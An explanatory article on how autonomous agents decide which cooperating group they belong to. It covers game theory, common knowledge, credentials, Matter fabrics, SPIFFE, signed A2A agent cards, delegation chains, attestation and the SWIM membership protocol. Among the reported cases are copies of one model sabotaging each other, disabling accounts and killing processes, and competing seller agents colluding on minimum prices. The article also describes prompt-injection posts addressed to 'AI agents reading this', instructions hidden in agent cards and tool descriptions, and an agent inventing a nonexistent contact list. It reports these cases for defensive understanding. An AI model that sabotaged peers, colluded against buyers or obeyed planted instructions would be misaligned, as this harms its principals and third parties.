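# How autonomous agents identify the cooperating group they belong to, and the risks of misplaced trust and collusion

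## What it means for an agent to belong to a cooperating group

In computing, an agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and acts on them for someone who doesn't direct every step. Examples include a bot that trades shares and the controller of a driverless forklift. The newer kind runs on a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. Software around the model lets it plan a step, carry it out with a tool, check the result and repeat. When several agents can affect what the others do or know, engineers call them a multi-agent system.

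In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several of its business functions. But agents can still interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and customers have begun to send their own agents to services that companies built for people.

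An agent among other agents has to decide which of them it is working with and how far to rely on them. A cooperating group is a set of agents that act together towards some end, whether or not anyone assigned them to it. An observer can easily apply that definition afterwards, but it is much less helpful to an agent that is still acting, partly because "my group" can mean at least four different things.

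### Four meanings of "my group"

An agent's group can mean the agents that have the same principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the field, uses "principal" in this sense, and Reid and colleagues add that responsibility for the agent's actions ultimately lies with the principal. The group can also mean the agents on an agreed list of current members, held by each member or by a service. It can also mean the agents whose interests coincide with the agent's own. Lastly, an agent may count as its group the agents it regards as its own kind, such as those built on the same model or those that write the way it does.

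A warehouse example shows how much these can differ. Two rival retailers, Alder and Birch, rent space in the same warehouse. Each has a scheduling agent that books loading docks. Both firms bought from the same vendor, so the schedulers are copies, meaning separate running agents that use the same underlying model. One of Alder's suppliers has a purchasing agent that needs Alder's expected orders for next week. Alder also owns a forklift with a simple controller that fetches pallets on request. The warehouse operator keeps a list of the agents that may book docks. An unknown bot then sends Alder's scheduler a message, in fluent and rather familiar prose, asking for the next day's bookings.

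| As seen from Alder's scheduler | Same principal? | On the list? | Interests coincide? | Own kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's scheduler | No | Yes | Hardly: both want the early docks | Yes, a copy |
| Supplier's purchasing agent | No | Yes | On punctual delivery, not on price | No |
| Forklift controller | Yes | No, it books nothing | Yes, so far as it has any | No |
| Unknown bot | Unknown | No | Unknown | Its style suggests so |

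The bot may belong to a haulier with a late lorry, in which case its interests fit Alder's well enough, or it may belong to a thief.

Of the signs that two agents belong to the same group, being copies of the same model is the most likely to mislead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the instances soon treated one another as saboteurs and began sabotaging each other. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that found and killed competing processes. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, some only after one agent had locked the others out. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6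 ended by force or never settled. Two departments of one firm could easily give their agents conflicting orders like these, so agents with the same principal don't necessarily share interests either.

Agents that share an instruction don't necessarily belong to a cooperating group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes symmetric goals from identical ones. Two agents have symmetric goals if each wants a prize that only one can win, and identical goals if they are on a team that wins or loses together. If two schedulers working for different firms are both told "Get my firm the earliest dock", they have the same instruction but must compete to carry it out.

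Reid and colleagues distinguish three grounds for trusting another agent that correspond to three of the four meanings. Direct knowledge of where an agent comes from suits agents of one principal. A third party that vouches for the agent suits a member list. Inference from behaviour, which they warn is open to manipulation, is how one would usually judge interests. Their scheme does not include likeness. That seems right as a default, but the case for likeness is better than it first looks, and a game is the simplest way to show this.

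### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Here, a scheduler cooperates by booking only the docks it needs and defects by block-booking the early ones. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

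Alder's scheduler scores more by defecting, whatever Birch's does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Birch's cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch's defects. The same is true for Birch's scheduler, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Each meaning of "my group" affects these payoffs differently. A single principal that owned both schedulers would care about their combined payoff, which is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating always raises that total, so the dilemma disappears, provided each agent really works for the total. If the agents' interests already coincide, there was no dilemma to begin with. Being on a member list changes nothing by itself, but a sanction attached to the list can help. With these payoffs, a fine of more than 2 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does.

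*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an argument for cooperating with similar agents, which the writer Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If my opponent is similar enough to me, it will probably choose as I do, so I should compare only the outcomes where we both cooperate (3 each) and both defect (1 each), and therefore cooperate. Philosophers dispute whether this is sound. Even if it is, it helps only if agents reason that way, and Anthropic's agents did not. In a repeated version of the game, in which they could talk to one another, the copies all settled on the same strategy, as the argument assumes, but they all defected at the same time and their rewards collapsed.

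### Being a member, believing it, and everyone knowing it

Suppose the hall's operator adds the supplier's agent to the list at nine, and Alder's scheduler refreshes its own copy at ten. For an hour, the scheduler treats a member as an outsider. It is worse if the operator removes an agent, because the scheduler then spends an hour sharing confidential information with an agent that no longer belongs to the group. The list determines which agents are members, but each agent's beliefs about membership depend on its own records, so those beliefs can be wrong in either direction.

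Another condition concerns what the members know about each other's knowledge. In the technical sense used here, which doesn't require a mind, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with what the agent has received so far. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) illustrates the levels of such knowledge with two climbers, Agnes and Bertram. Both see a thunderstorm coming, but neither knows whether the other has seen it, so their knowledge is shared only to a depth of one. Bertram sends a message that he will head for the base. When it arrives, Agnes knows his plan, but Bertram doesn't know that she does. If she replies, she doesn't know whether her reply arrived. Each message that arrives adds a level, but its sender can't tell that it arrived. Common knowledge requires every level: everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without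 end.

This matters in practice when two agents have to act at once. Say an oversized delivery needs both Alder's and Birch's halves of an aisle clear at 14:00. If only one scheduler clears its half, it loses an afternoon's bookings and the delivery still does not fit. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses studied a military version of this problem, in which two generals can win only by attacking together and communicate by messengers who may never arrive. They proved that under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. Unreliable messengers cannot produce common knowledge, so the generals cannot attack.

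*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) extends the result to all simultaneous actions, showing that the agents must have common knowledge of every condition the action requires. If clearing the aisle requires that Birch's scheduler belong to the group, then its membership must also be common knowledge. Being on the list is not enough, even if both schedulers have read it. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for games in which both players incur a loss if one moves without the other, and its result holds for any communication technology.

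It is less clear how much this matters in a real warehouse, because the proofs concern actions that must be simultaneous and never go wrong, and most joint work is not that strict. The forklift needs an order and the scheduler needs a receipt. Where a small chance of failure is tolerable, a few acknowledgements and a deadline are enough. A group also does not need a fixed membership. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023) gives the example of firefighters, who start clearing a building before all of them have arrived and before anyone knows who is coming. Its formal model replaces the fixed set of members with a function that gives the members at each moment, and only the beliefs of those current members count. In the aisle example, the requirement would apply to whichever agents are on the list at 14:00, identified by role rather than by name.

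### What membership licenses, and how attackers use it

Agents share data with members of their group, accept instructions from them and skip checks on them, which they would not do with strangers. Each of these saves work, which is much of the point of having a group, but also gives outsiders a reason to get in. Buhnova (2022), in *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything*, warns that malicious agents can join a network with their intentions "hidden behind announced collaborative goals". She also notes that trust is asymmetric, so if Alder's scheduler relies on the supplier's agent, it doesn't follow that the supplier's agent relies on Alder's.

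If the supplier's purchasing agent also sells to Birch and handles both customers in one running conversation, it can reveal Alder's order volumes in a reply to Birch. This can happen without an attack, and an attacker would only need to become the next customer to exploit it. Reid and colleagues call this context leakage and attribute it to developers training language models to serve one user at a time. They cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising multi-party meetings leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, despite explicit privacy instructions in the prompt. Agents with shared interests still need limits on which data each can access. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) keeps some documents or records private to each role even in its test scenarios with fully cooperative teams, and it enforces these limits through credentials or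 network routes because a prompt alone might not be enough.

An outsider can also influence the group more directly, by giving its members instructions. The unknown bot cannot open a dock gate, but Alder's scheduler can, so the bot asks the scheduler. If the scheduler mistakes the request for an authorized order and complies, it becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, an agent that uses its permissions on behalf of one that lacks them. Reid and colleagues argue that language models are prone to this mistake because their training seldom teaches them to question the authority behind a prompt. Some attackers explicitly appeal to the agents' likeness to one another. In a risk assessment that Reid and colleagues cite, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions on a social platform for AI agents, including 60 copies of a post by one actor that addressed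 the "AI agents reading this". Reid and colleagues propose checking authority afresh at every privileged action and passing on less authority at each hand-over. They recommend this even where one firm owns every agent, which implies that a common principal is not a sufficient reason to obey.

Skipping checks can cause harm even without an attacker. In mid-2025, several AI agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Claude Sonnet went to look for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Anyone able to write to the shared folder could have caused the same thing on purpose.

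Across company lines, where this check is missing, an agent might rely on somebody else's. The supplier's agent might pass on the unknown bot with a trust score of 0.9. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a bare score is worse than no score if the receiver takes it at face value, because the agent that formed the judgement worked under different norms. The 0.9 might have meant that the bot pays its invoices on time, which has no bearing on whether it should see Alder's bookings.

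### Cooperation, coalition and collusion

Cooperation is acting together towards some end. A coalition is a subset of agents that coordinate their choices; *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) requires only that it have at least two members. Neither word implies wrongdoing, but collusion does, because it is coordination within a coalition at the expense of the members' principals or of third parties.

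Papers differ on whose loss makes cooperation count as collusion. Nakamura and colleagues study agents that are supposed to serve one joint task. They count a coalition as colluding if its choices lower the result on that task by at least a set amount, Δ, compared with what the same system achieves without collusion. If the hall normally clears 40 lorries a day and a side deal between two agents reduces that to 34, the pair is colluding for any Δ up to 6. Two clumsy agents could cause the same drop, so Nakamura and colleagues examine the agents' messages as well as their actions. Reid and colleagues consider markets, where the firms that deploy the agents typically gain and consumers lose. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), outsiders such as the platform's operator judge whether there is collusion, regardless of whether the agents consider themselves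 better off. The paper's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

If outsiders decide whether a group is cooperating or colluding, an agent inside the group may be unable to tell which it is doing. Suppose Alder's and Birch's schedulers stop competing for the six o'clock dock and take it on alternate days. If docks are free and the operator wants short queues, this is the teamwork the operator hoped for. If the operator auctions the docks, the same arrangement is bid-rigging. The schedulers' messages could be identical in both cases, and so could their payoffs, 3 each, because the prisoner's dilemma table doesn't include the operator's payoff.

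Anthropic's agents played competing sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had opened by remarking that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offering to coordinate who would cover which niche. That offer would be considerate among colleagues, but these agents were competitors, and the buyers were not on the channel.

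## Membership granted by an authority: credentials, device networks and agent cards

The unknown bot that asked Alder's scheduler for the next day's bookings could have belonged to a haulier or a thief, and the scheduler could not tell which from the message. If the warehouse operator had vouched for the haulier's bot beforehand, in a form that software can check, the scheduler would have had more evidence than the message's writing style. The usual form is a credential, a signed statement, checkable by others, that the holder of a key has a certain identity or role. Websites have used credentials to prove their identity to browsers since the 1990s.

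### How a credential works

A digital signature needs a pair of keys, which a program generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone may have the public key, which can only check signatures. If *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), then Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) succeeds, and it fails if anyone changes a single character of the message *m*. In the warehouse, admission would go like this:

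1. The haulier's bot generates a key pair. It sends the operator its public key in a request signed with the private key.
2. The operator finds out who is really asking. Cryptography is no help here, and someone has to look up the haulier's contract or ring its office.
3. The operator signs a statement that this public key belongs to the haulier's bot, that the bot is in the dock-booking group, and that the statement lapses at 18:00. This is the credential.
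4. The bot sends the credential to Alder's scheduler, which checks the signature against the operator's public key. Alder's engineers installed that key when they set the scheduler up.
5. The scheduler sends the bot a fresh random number to sign. A correct signature proves that the bot holds the private key and has not just copied somebody else's credential.

The operator's key is the root of trust, which means every identity check depends on it. Larger organisations keep this root key offline and use it only to sign a few intermediate keys, which then sign the everyday credentials. To check a credential, a peer verifies each signature in turn, back to the root key. The organisation can replace a stolen intermediate key fairly easily, but someone who steals the root key can admit anyone to the group, and the members cannot tell.

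The operator also needs a way to end membership. It can publish a list of revoked credentials, which helps only if members keep fetching it, or issue credentials that expire quickly. If credentials last a day and nobody checks a list, a thief can use a stolen key for up to 24 hours. One-hour credentials cut that to an hour, but every member loses its membership if a fault stops the operator from issuing new ones for more than an hour.

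### A household: the Matter fabric

Matter is a smart-home standard from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon. Its devices cooperate in a group called a fabric, in which every device has a certificate that traces back to the same root certificate authority.

Suppose a household adds a door lock. The owner scans a code on the lock with a phone app, which uses the passcode in it to open an encrypted session. The lock presents a certificate that its maker installed at the factory, so the app can check that the lock is a genuine certified product. The lock then generates a new key pair for this home only. The app's certificate authority signs a node operational certificate containing the lock's new public key, a number identifying the lock and a fabric identifier, which is a number for the fabric. The app also installs the fabric's root certificate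 on the lock. From then on, the lock and a hallway switch can check each other's certificates directly, even when the internet is down. Two households could use the same fabric identifier, so devices recognise a fabric by that number together with the root's public key.

The switch needs more than membership in the fabric to open the door. Each device keeps its own access control list, and the lock accepts the switch's commands only if an entry on the lock's list covers the switch. To remove a switch, the owner can send it a command to delete its certificate, but a stolen switch may never receive the command, so the owner should also delete the switch's entries from the other devices' lists.

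### A company's software: the SPIFFE trust domain

A company may start thousands of programs a day, too many for anyone to scan a code for each. Giving each program a password at start-up would still require the system issuing the passwords to identify the program first. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for identifying programs in this situation. The group in SPIFFE is called a trust domain and is usually one organisation or one of its computing environments. Every program gets a name within its trust domain, such as "scheduler" in Alder's domain.

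SPIRE, the standard's reference software, runs a small service on each machine. The central server first checks the machine itself, for instance with evidence from the cloud provider. When Alder's scheduler starts, it requests an identity from the local service without presenting a secret. The service uses the operating system to identify which user account or container sent the request, then compares the result with entries an administrator registered. If they match, the scheduler receives a certificate, valid for one hour by default, and the public keys of the domain's root. SPIRE renews the certificate automatically.

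The certificate therefore identifies a place where software runs. Anyone who can run code in the scheduler's container gets the scheduler's name, and if two AI agents share one process, SPIRE can't tell them apart. Two companies can exchange root keys, which SPIFFE calls federation. Alder's scheduler could then confirm that a message came from Birch's scheduler, but Alder would still have to decide what that scheduler may do.

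### A card for strangers: the Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is meant for agents whose owners may have no such arrangement. Google launched it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). An agent that offers services publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that lists its name, provider, skills, network address and required login method. Other agents usually find the card at a standard location on the provider's domain.

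According to *Card Signing*, in the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, the client fetches the agent card before any trust exists, so someone who substitutes a false card can send the client's work to another machine or remove the login requirement. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, calls an unsigned card "a suggestion" and relays two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, or hide instructions in the card's descriptions, which the client feeds to its language model.

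A signature on the card helps against the first attack. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the signer removes the signature field and any default values, puts the remaining fields in a fixed order without extra whitespace, and signs the result. The client prepares the card the same way, so that both work on identical bytes, and then checks the signature. A header gives the key's identifier and may also give a URL for downloading the public key.

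That address is a weak point. Suppose a thief copies the card of Alder's supplier, changes the network address, signs the card with their own key and adds a link to that key. A client that follows the link will find the signature valid. To catch the forgery, the client must either already hold the supplier's key, which the specification permits, or accept only a link to the supplier's own domain. The second check relies on the web's certificate authorities. A2A has no common root of trust, whereas a Matter lock or a SPIFFE program receives one when it joins.

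Signing is also optional under the specification, though it recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In AG2, developers must enable signing and verification separately. If a client accepts unsigned cards, a forger can delete the signature, so the protection depends on clients rejecting them. The specification forbids the use of expired or revoked keys, but its signing rules don't set out how a client should find out that a key has been revoked, and its sample card has a version number but no expiry date.

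The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* presents signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare disagrees, arguing on the Agentic AI Foundation's site that a signature protects the card's integrity and that the client must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. The thief's card supports this argument because its signature identifies a key that nobody has yet connected to the supplier.

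Public agent cards are still rare. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that A2A has more than 150 supporting organisations and is in production use at banks and on mobile phones, so most A2A agents probably run inside companies and platforms where a public scan can't reach them. The study also lists ten ways to manipulate a card. A provider could use several of them in a validly signed card, for instance by exaggerating what its agent can do. The study's defence is to have a language model read each card before the client contacts the agent. The best model caught 97.0% of the attacks planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. Attackers who know about the filter would presumably evade it more often.

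### Delegation, and where the chain breaks

Suppose Alder's scheduler starts a helper agent to settle next week's orders with the supplier's purchasing agent. The supplier's agent needs evidence that the helper acts for Alder. It is safer for each agent to sign a new statement granting narrower permissions to the next agent's key than to lend out its own credential. If the scheduler lent the helper its credential, the supplier's agent couldn't tell the two apart, Alder's logs would attribute the helper's actions to the scheduler, and the helper could book docks as well as discuss orders.

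| Signed by | About the key of | Permits | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Scheduler | Booking docks, sharing order forecasts | 18:00 |
| Scheduler | Helper | Sharing next week's forecast with the supplier | 15:00 |
| Helper | Route planner | Booking dock 4 | 17:00 |

The supplier's agent checks the signatures back to Alder's key and allows only what every statement in the chain permits, until the first of them expires. The helper may therefore share one forecast until 15:00. The route planner isn't allowed to do anything, although its statement has a valid signature, because the helper couldn't pass on a right to book docks that it didn't have.

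*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) proposes chains of this kind for agents that start other agents. Each agent gets its identity from a template signed by a certificate authority, and dealings between organisations need explicit authorisation. The proposal builds on ordinary certificates and on OAuth 2.0, a standard that gives one program limited access to a user's data in another.

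OAuth already has an extension for delegation, RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020. A token can identify the party whose authority an agent uses, the agent now using it, and, in a nested record, the agents that used it earlier. The receiver must ignore those earlier agents when it decides on access. It therefore could not refuse a request because one of them was compromised, although an investigator could later see in the token that the request had passed through that agent.

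The way agents ask for permission can also break a chain. If an A2A agent lacks an authorisation it needs, it can pause the task and ask the agent that gave it the work. That agent can pass the request back further, until it reaches someone who can approve it. If the approved credential then comes back through the agents' messages, every agent on the way can read it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that asked, over a separate secure channel. Where that isn't possible, the credential should work only for that agent, and the sender should encrypt it if it contains anything sensitive. Ghumare adds that a credential given during one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the same task.

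These rules protect the credential but not the description of what it is for, so the person at the top may be approving a request that three agents have reworded. Revocation can also go unnoticed. If Alder revokes the scheduler's credential at noon, any peer that checks only the last link will still treat the helper's statement as valid until 15:00.

### Remote attestation: what code is running

All the checks so far concern keys. If an attacker replaces the scheduler's program but leaves its key in place, the signatures remain valid. Remote attestation addresses this by giving a peer evidence of what code a machine has loaded.

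A security chip keeps a running fingerprint *r* of the software. Before each piece of code starts, the code that is already running computes its hash, a short value that changes if the code changes, and the chip updates the fingerprint:

*r*(new) = hash( *r*(old), hash(code) )

The final value of *r* depends on every piece of code and the order in which the pieces load. The peer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with *r*, using a key that the chip's manufacturer certified. The peer then compares *r* with the value it expects for an approved version. The peer's root of trust is now the chip's manufacturer. The certificate in the Matter lock proves less, because it shows who made the lock but not, by itself, what software the lock now runs.

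*The Internet of Collaborating Things* (Hanafy, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers designed these methods for fixed installations, where the checker and the device already have a relationship. Many cheap devices also lack the hardware for protected execution, and Alder's forklift controller may well be one of them.

Language-model agents are harder to verify by attestation because what they do also depends on the text they read after start-up, which the fingerprint leaves out. Attestation can cover the scheduler's program and, if the model runs on the same machine, the model too. If the program instead sends its text to a model on another company's servers, the chip measures only the software around the model. At best, attestation could prove to Alder's scheduler that Birch's is a copy, but not what Birch had told that copy to do that morning.

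### A device arrives where nobody knows it

Hanafy and colleagues consider a delivery robot that enters a building whose managers have no relationship with the robot's operator. They propose that the building's control software detect the robot, read its claims about its operator, firmware and errand, and check its credentials and attestation. An AI agent compares the results with the managers' standing rules, for example that delivery robots may use the lobby cameras but no residential devices. If the agent's decision passes a set of validity checks, the control software gives the robot short-lived signed tokens for resources such as the map, the lift and one door lock. The building's messaging system checks a token each time it is used, and the control software cancels the tokens when the robot leaves.

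This is a position paper, so it offers a design and no test results. Its weakest step is the credential check, because the building needs a reason to trust whoever signed the robot's credential. Hanafy and colleagues list this as an open problem and say that existing agent protocols, including A2A, don't cover it. They also concede that an AI agent built on a language model could grant a visitor too much access, and that nobody has settled who is responsible for harm done by a visiting device. The building also can't take back what the robot has already learned, such as the floor plan.

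One solution is for organizations to exchange root keys in advance, as they do in SPIFFE federation. This works for two companies with a contract, but 1,000 robot operators and building managers would need 499,500 exchanges to cover every pair.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ACPs*, propose that trusted providers such as telecoms operators issue every agent an identifier bound to its owner's identity, and that a tree of registration servers under a single shared root record what agents can do. A building could then at least find out who owns a robot it is dealing with. However, whoever controls the root can shut out any agent, and anyone who steals the root's key can impersonate all of them. Liu and colleagues assume that telecoms operators deserve this trust, which people in many countries would dispute.

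### Where the standards stand in late 2026

A2A is the furthest along. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over the protocol in August 2026. It dates the first stable version, 1.0, to March 2026 and says that version added signed cards. Ghumare traces the signature field to version 0.3, from July 2025, and says 1.0 settled how to produce and check a signature. A2A still has no standard registry of agents, so each company has to build or buy its own index of whom its agents may deal with.

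The IETF has finished several of the parts, including the OAuth extension and a general architecture for remote attestation, and has a working group on identity for software that spans several systems. Trujillo's proposal for whole chains of agents is only an individual submission, which anyone may make, and it lapses on 1 March 2027 unless its author renews it.

The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds worked examples of security technology for the standards agency NIST. In February 2026 it published a non-binding concept paper proposing a project on identity and authorisation for software agents, and asked for comments on using existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE.

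### What a valid credential leaves unproven

If the haulier's bot passes all these checks, Alder's scheduler can tell that the operator admitted the holder of this key, and perhaps what program the holder runs, but not what the bot is trying to achieve. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Security of Internet of Agents*, describe agents that gain entry by stating a legitimate purpose, such as a data query to a government agent, and then probe for confidential information. They recommend that systems keep checking an agent after admission by comparing its conduct with its history and its current task. This makes it harder for an agent to change its behaviour suddenly, but an agent that was dishonest from the start has no honest history to compare against.

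A credential also doesn't make the bot's statements true. The bot can sign a false arrival time as easily as a correct one, and the signature only makes it harder for the haulier to deny having sent it. A credential doesn't show that its holder has only one credential either, since a single firm might obtain fifty of them for fifty bots.

Even an honest haulier's bot can end up following an attacker's instructions. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which instructions hidden in the description of an apparently harmless tool cause an agent that reads it to open restricted files or run commands its owner never asked for. If the haulier's bot reads such a description, its key, credential and program stay the same. It signs the attacker's requests with the haulier's key, and Alder's scheduler, having checked the signature, has more reason to comply than it had with the unknown bot.

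## How members keep the same list of who is in the group

A credential can show that the warehouse operator admitted the haulier's bot at nine, but not that the bot is still running at ten. Agents crash, leave and lose their connections, so members need a current list of who is in the group, preferably the same one. Suppose five agents share out the loading docks without a central service: Alder's scheduler, Birch's scheduler, the haulier's bot, the supplier's purchasing agent and the hall's gate controller. Each keeps its own list, and the first agent on the list assigns the docks. If two members' lists start with different agents, both of those agents may assign dock 4.

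### Why the lists diverge

Messages take time, so if the purchasing agent announces that it is leaving, Birch's scheduler may hear of it a minute after Alder's. Crashes cause more trouble because a crashed agent sends no notice, and the others can't tell its silence from that of an agent that is overloaded or cut off. *Using Process Groups to Implement Failure Detection in Asynchronous Environments* (Ricciardi and Birman, 1991) examines asynchronous systems, which have no upper limit on how long a message can take. In such a system, a member can suspect that another has crashed but can never be sure.

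Machine failures are frequent in a large group. In the lecture slides *Failure Detection and Membership, Grids*, Gupta (2017) calculates that if each machine fails once every ten years on average, a data centre with 12,000 machines has a failure about every 7.2 hours.

A failure detector decides when a member has been silent long enough to be suspected of crashing. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, describe detectors by two properties. Completeness means the detector eventually suspects every crashed member. Accuracy limits how often it suspects members that are still running. According to Gupta, no detector can guarantee both on a network that loses messages, so practical ones guarantee completeness and allow some false suspicions. Engineers can adjust the balance by changing the timeout. With a two-second timeout, the group notices crashes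 quickly but removes many slow members by mistake, while a one-minute timeout lets a dead agent hold a dock for most of that minute.

### The SWIM protocol

In the simplest kind of detector, every member regularly sends every other member a message to show that it is running. A group of 1,000 would need 999,000 messages per round. Das, Gupta and Motivala published a cheaper method in 2002, the Scalable Weakly-consistent Infection-style Process Group Membership protocol, or SWIM. It works in rounds called protocol periods:

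1. Alder's scheduler picks another member at random, say Birch's scheduler, and sends it a short message called a ping. If Birch's scheduler acknowledges it in time, the check is over.
2. If no reply comes, Alder's scheduler asks *k* other members to ping Birch's and pass on any reply. This covers the case where only the connection between Alder and Birch is bad.
3. If there is still no reply by the end of the period, Alder's scheduler marks Birch's as suspected and tells other members, who mark it too.
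4. Birch's scheduler can refute the suspicion when it hears of it. It raises its incarnation number, a counter that only it may increase, and sends out an "alive" message with the new number. The number lets members tell this message from an old one that arrived late.
5. If no refutation arrives before a timeout, the members remove Birch's scheduler from their lists.

Members spread changes to the list by gossip. They attach recent changes to the pings and replies they already send, and any member that receives a change passes it on the same way. The number of informed members grows roughly exponentially at first, so the time to reach every member grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

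Gupta also derives how long a crash goes unnoticed. In a group of *N*, each live member picks the crashed one with a probability of about 1/*N* per period. The probability that at least one of them picks it is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^(*N* − 1) ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 0.63

for large *N*. The expected wait is therefore 1/0.63, or exactly *e*/(*e* − 1), which is about 1.58 periods. It is the same for 500 members as for 50,000, because a larger group has more members to do the checking. Random choice does leave a small chance that nobody picks the crashed member for a long time. Das, Gupta and Motivala prevented this with a refinement in which each member works through a shuffled copy of its list, which limits the wait to 2*N* − 1 periods.

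The 1.58 periods cover only the wait for the first unanswered ping. When Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, ran SWIM with 128 members and one-second periods, the median time until a member declared a silent one failed was 12.4 seconds. The suspicion timeout accounted for about 10.5 of those seconds.

SWIM also assumes that members fail only by stopping, so an agent that answers every ping while sending false bookings stays on the list. It assumes that members report honestly, and one false announcement of a failure could remove a healthy agent, at least for a while. It also assumes that members process messages promptly. Dadgar and colleagues traced several urgent support requests to members that did not, and they write that such incidents are infrequent but can be very disruptive. When they overloaded four of the 100 machines in a test, healthy machines reported hundreds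 of failures of other healthy machines. An overloaded member reads replies late, so it suspects members that did reply. It also reads their refutations late, so it announces their removal to everyone else.

Their remedy, Lifeguard, makes each member allow for being the slow one itself. A member that misses several replies, or has to refute a suspicion about itself, lengthens its own timeouts. It also waits longer before removing a suspect unless other members independently report the same suspicion. In controlled tests, this cut false reports among healthy members from 1,326 to 25. The median detection time did not change, but the slowest detections took a second or two longer.

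Agents built on language models will probably have this problem often, since one tool call can keep an agent busy for minutes. If the program that answers pings must wait for the call to finish, the group will remove a healthy member. A separate program could answer during the call, but it would also keep answering for an agent that is stuck in a loop, so that agent would stay on the list.

### Agreed views and the majority rule

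Under SWIM, members' lists may differ for a while. This does little harm if an agent only needs a machine that can take a job, since it can try another. But agents deciding who assigns dock 4 need to have the same list. *Stable and Consistent Membership at Scale with Rapid* (2018) describes a system that adds an agreement step for this reason. Rapid waits for alerts about a member from several sources, groups failures that occur together, and then has the members agree on a single change to the list.

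Engineers call each agreed version of the list a view, and they number the views. View 7 might list all five warehouse agents, and view 8 might list all of them except the purchasing agent. Members can move from view 7 to view 8 at slightly different times, but all copies of view 8 must be identical. If each message carries the sender's view number, a receiver can tell whether the sender was working from the same list.

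In Ricciardi and Birman's protocol, one member acts as manager. To remove the purchasing agent, the manager tells the other members to stop accepting messages from it. The manager waits until each of them has either agreed or is also suspected of having failed, then orders them to install the new view. Even if the purchasing agent was only slow, the group treats it as dead, and it has to rejoin as a new member. If the manager stops responding, the most senior remaining member asks the others which views they have already installed, proposes the next view and, if enough of them agree, orders the change.

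"Enough" here means a majority of the current view. Suppose a cable fails and splits the group, with both schedulers and the gate controller on one side and the haulier's bot and the purchasing agent on the other. Each side stops receiving messages from the other. Without a majority rule, each would remove the other and carry on, and both could assign dock 4. Under the rule, the three agents can install a new view because three is a majority of five. The other two can't, so they have to stop assigning docks until the cable works again, even though neither is faulty.

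The rule works because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. That member can report what the earlier majority decided, so a later majority can't unknowingly contradict it. Once the three have installed their view, a majority is two of three, and the group could continue after losing another member. But if a group of four split two and two, neither side could continue.

In SWIM, by contrast, both sides of the split carry on with their own lists and merge them when the connection returns. The better approach depends on the work. A group that only shares weather data should probably keep going on both sides, but the agents assigning docks should not.

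### Why no protocol can guarantee agreement

*On the impossibility of group membership* (Chandra et al., 1996) proves that no protocol can keep a single sequence of views and always make progress in a fully asynchronous system where members may crash. This holds even if the group is allowed to remove or kill healthy members that it wrongly suspects.

That last condition matters because researchers already knew that agreement was impossible in such systems, but some thought membership was an exception. Ricciardi and Birman had argued that their own protocol was exempt because it could discount members that had not crashed. Schiper writes in *Practical Impact of Group Communication Theory* that the 1996 result ended such claims and that later work also found flaws in their specification.

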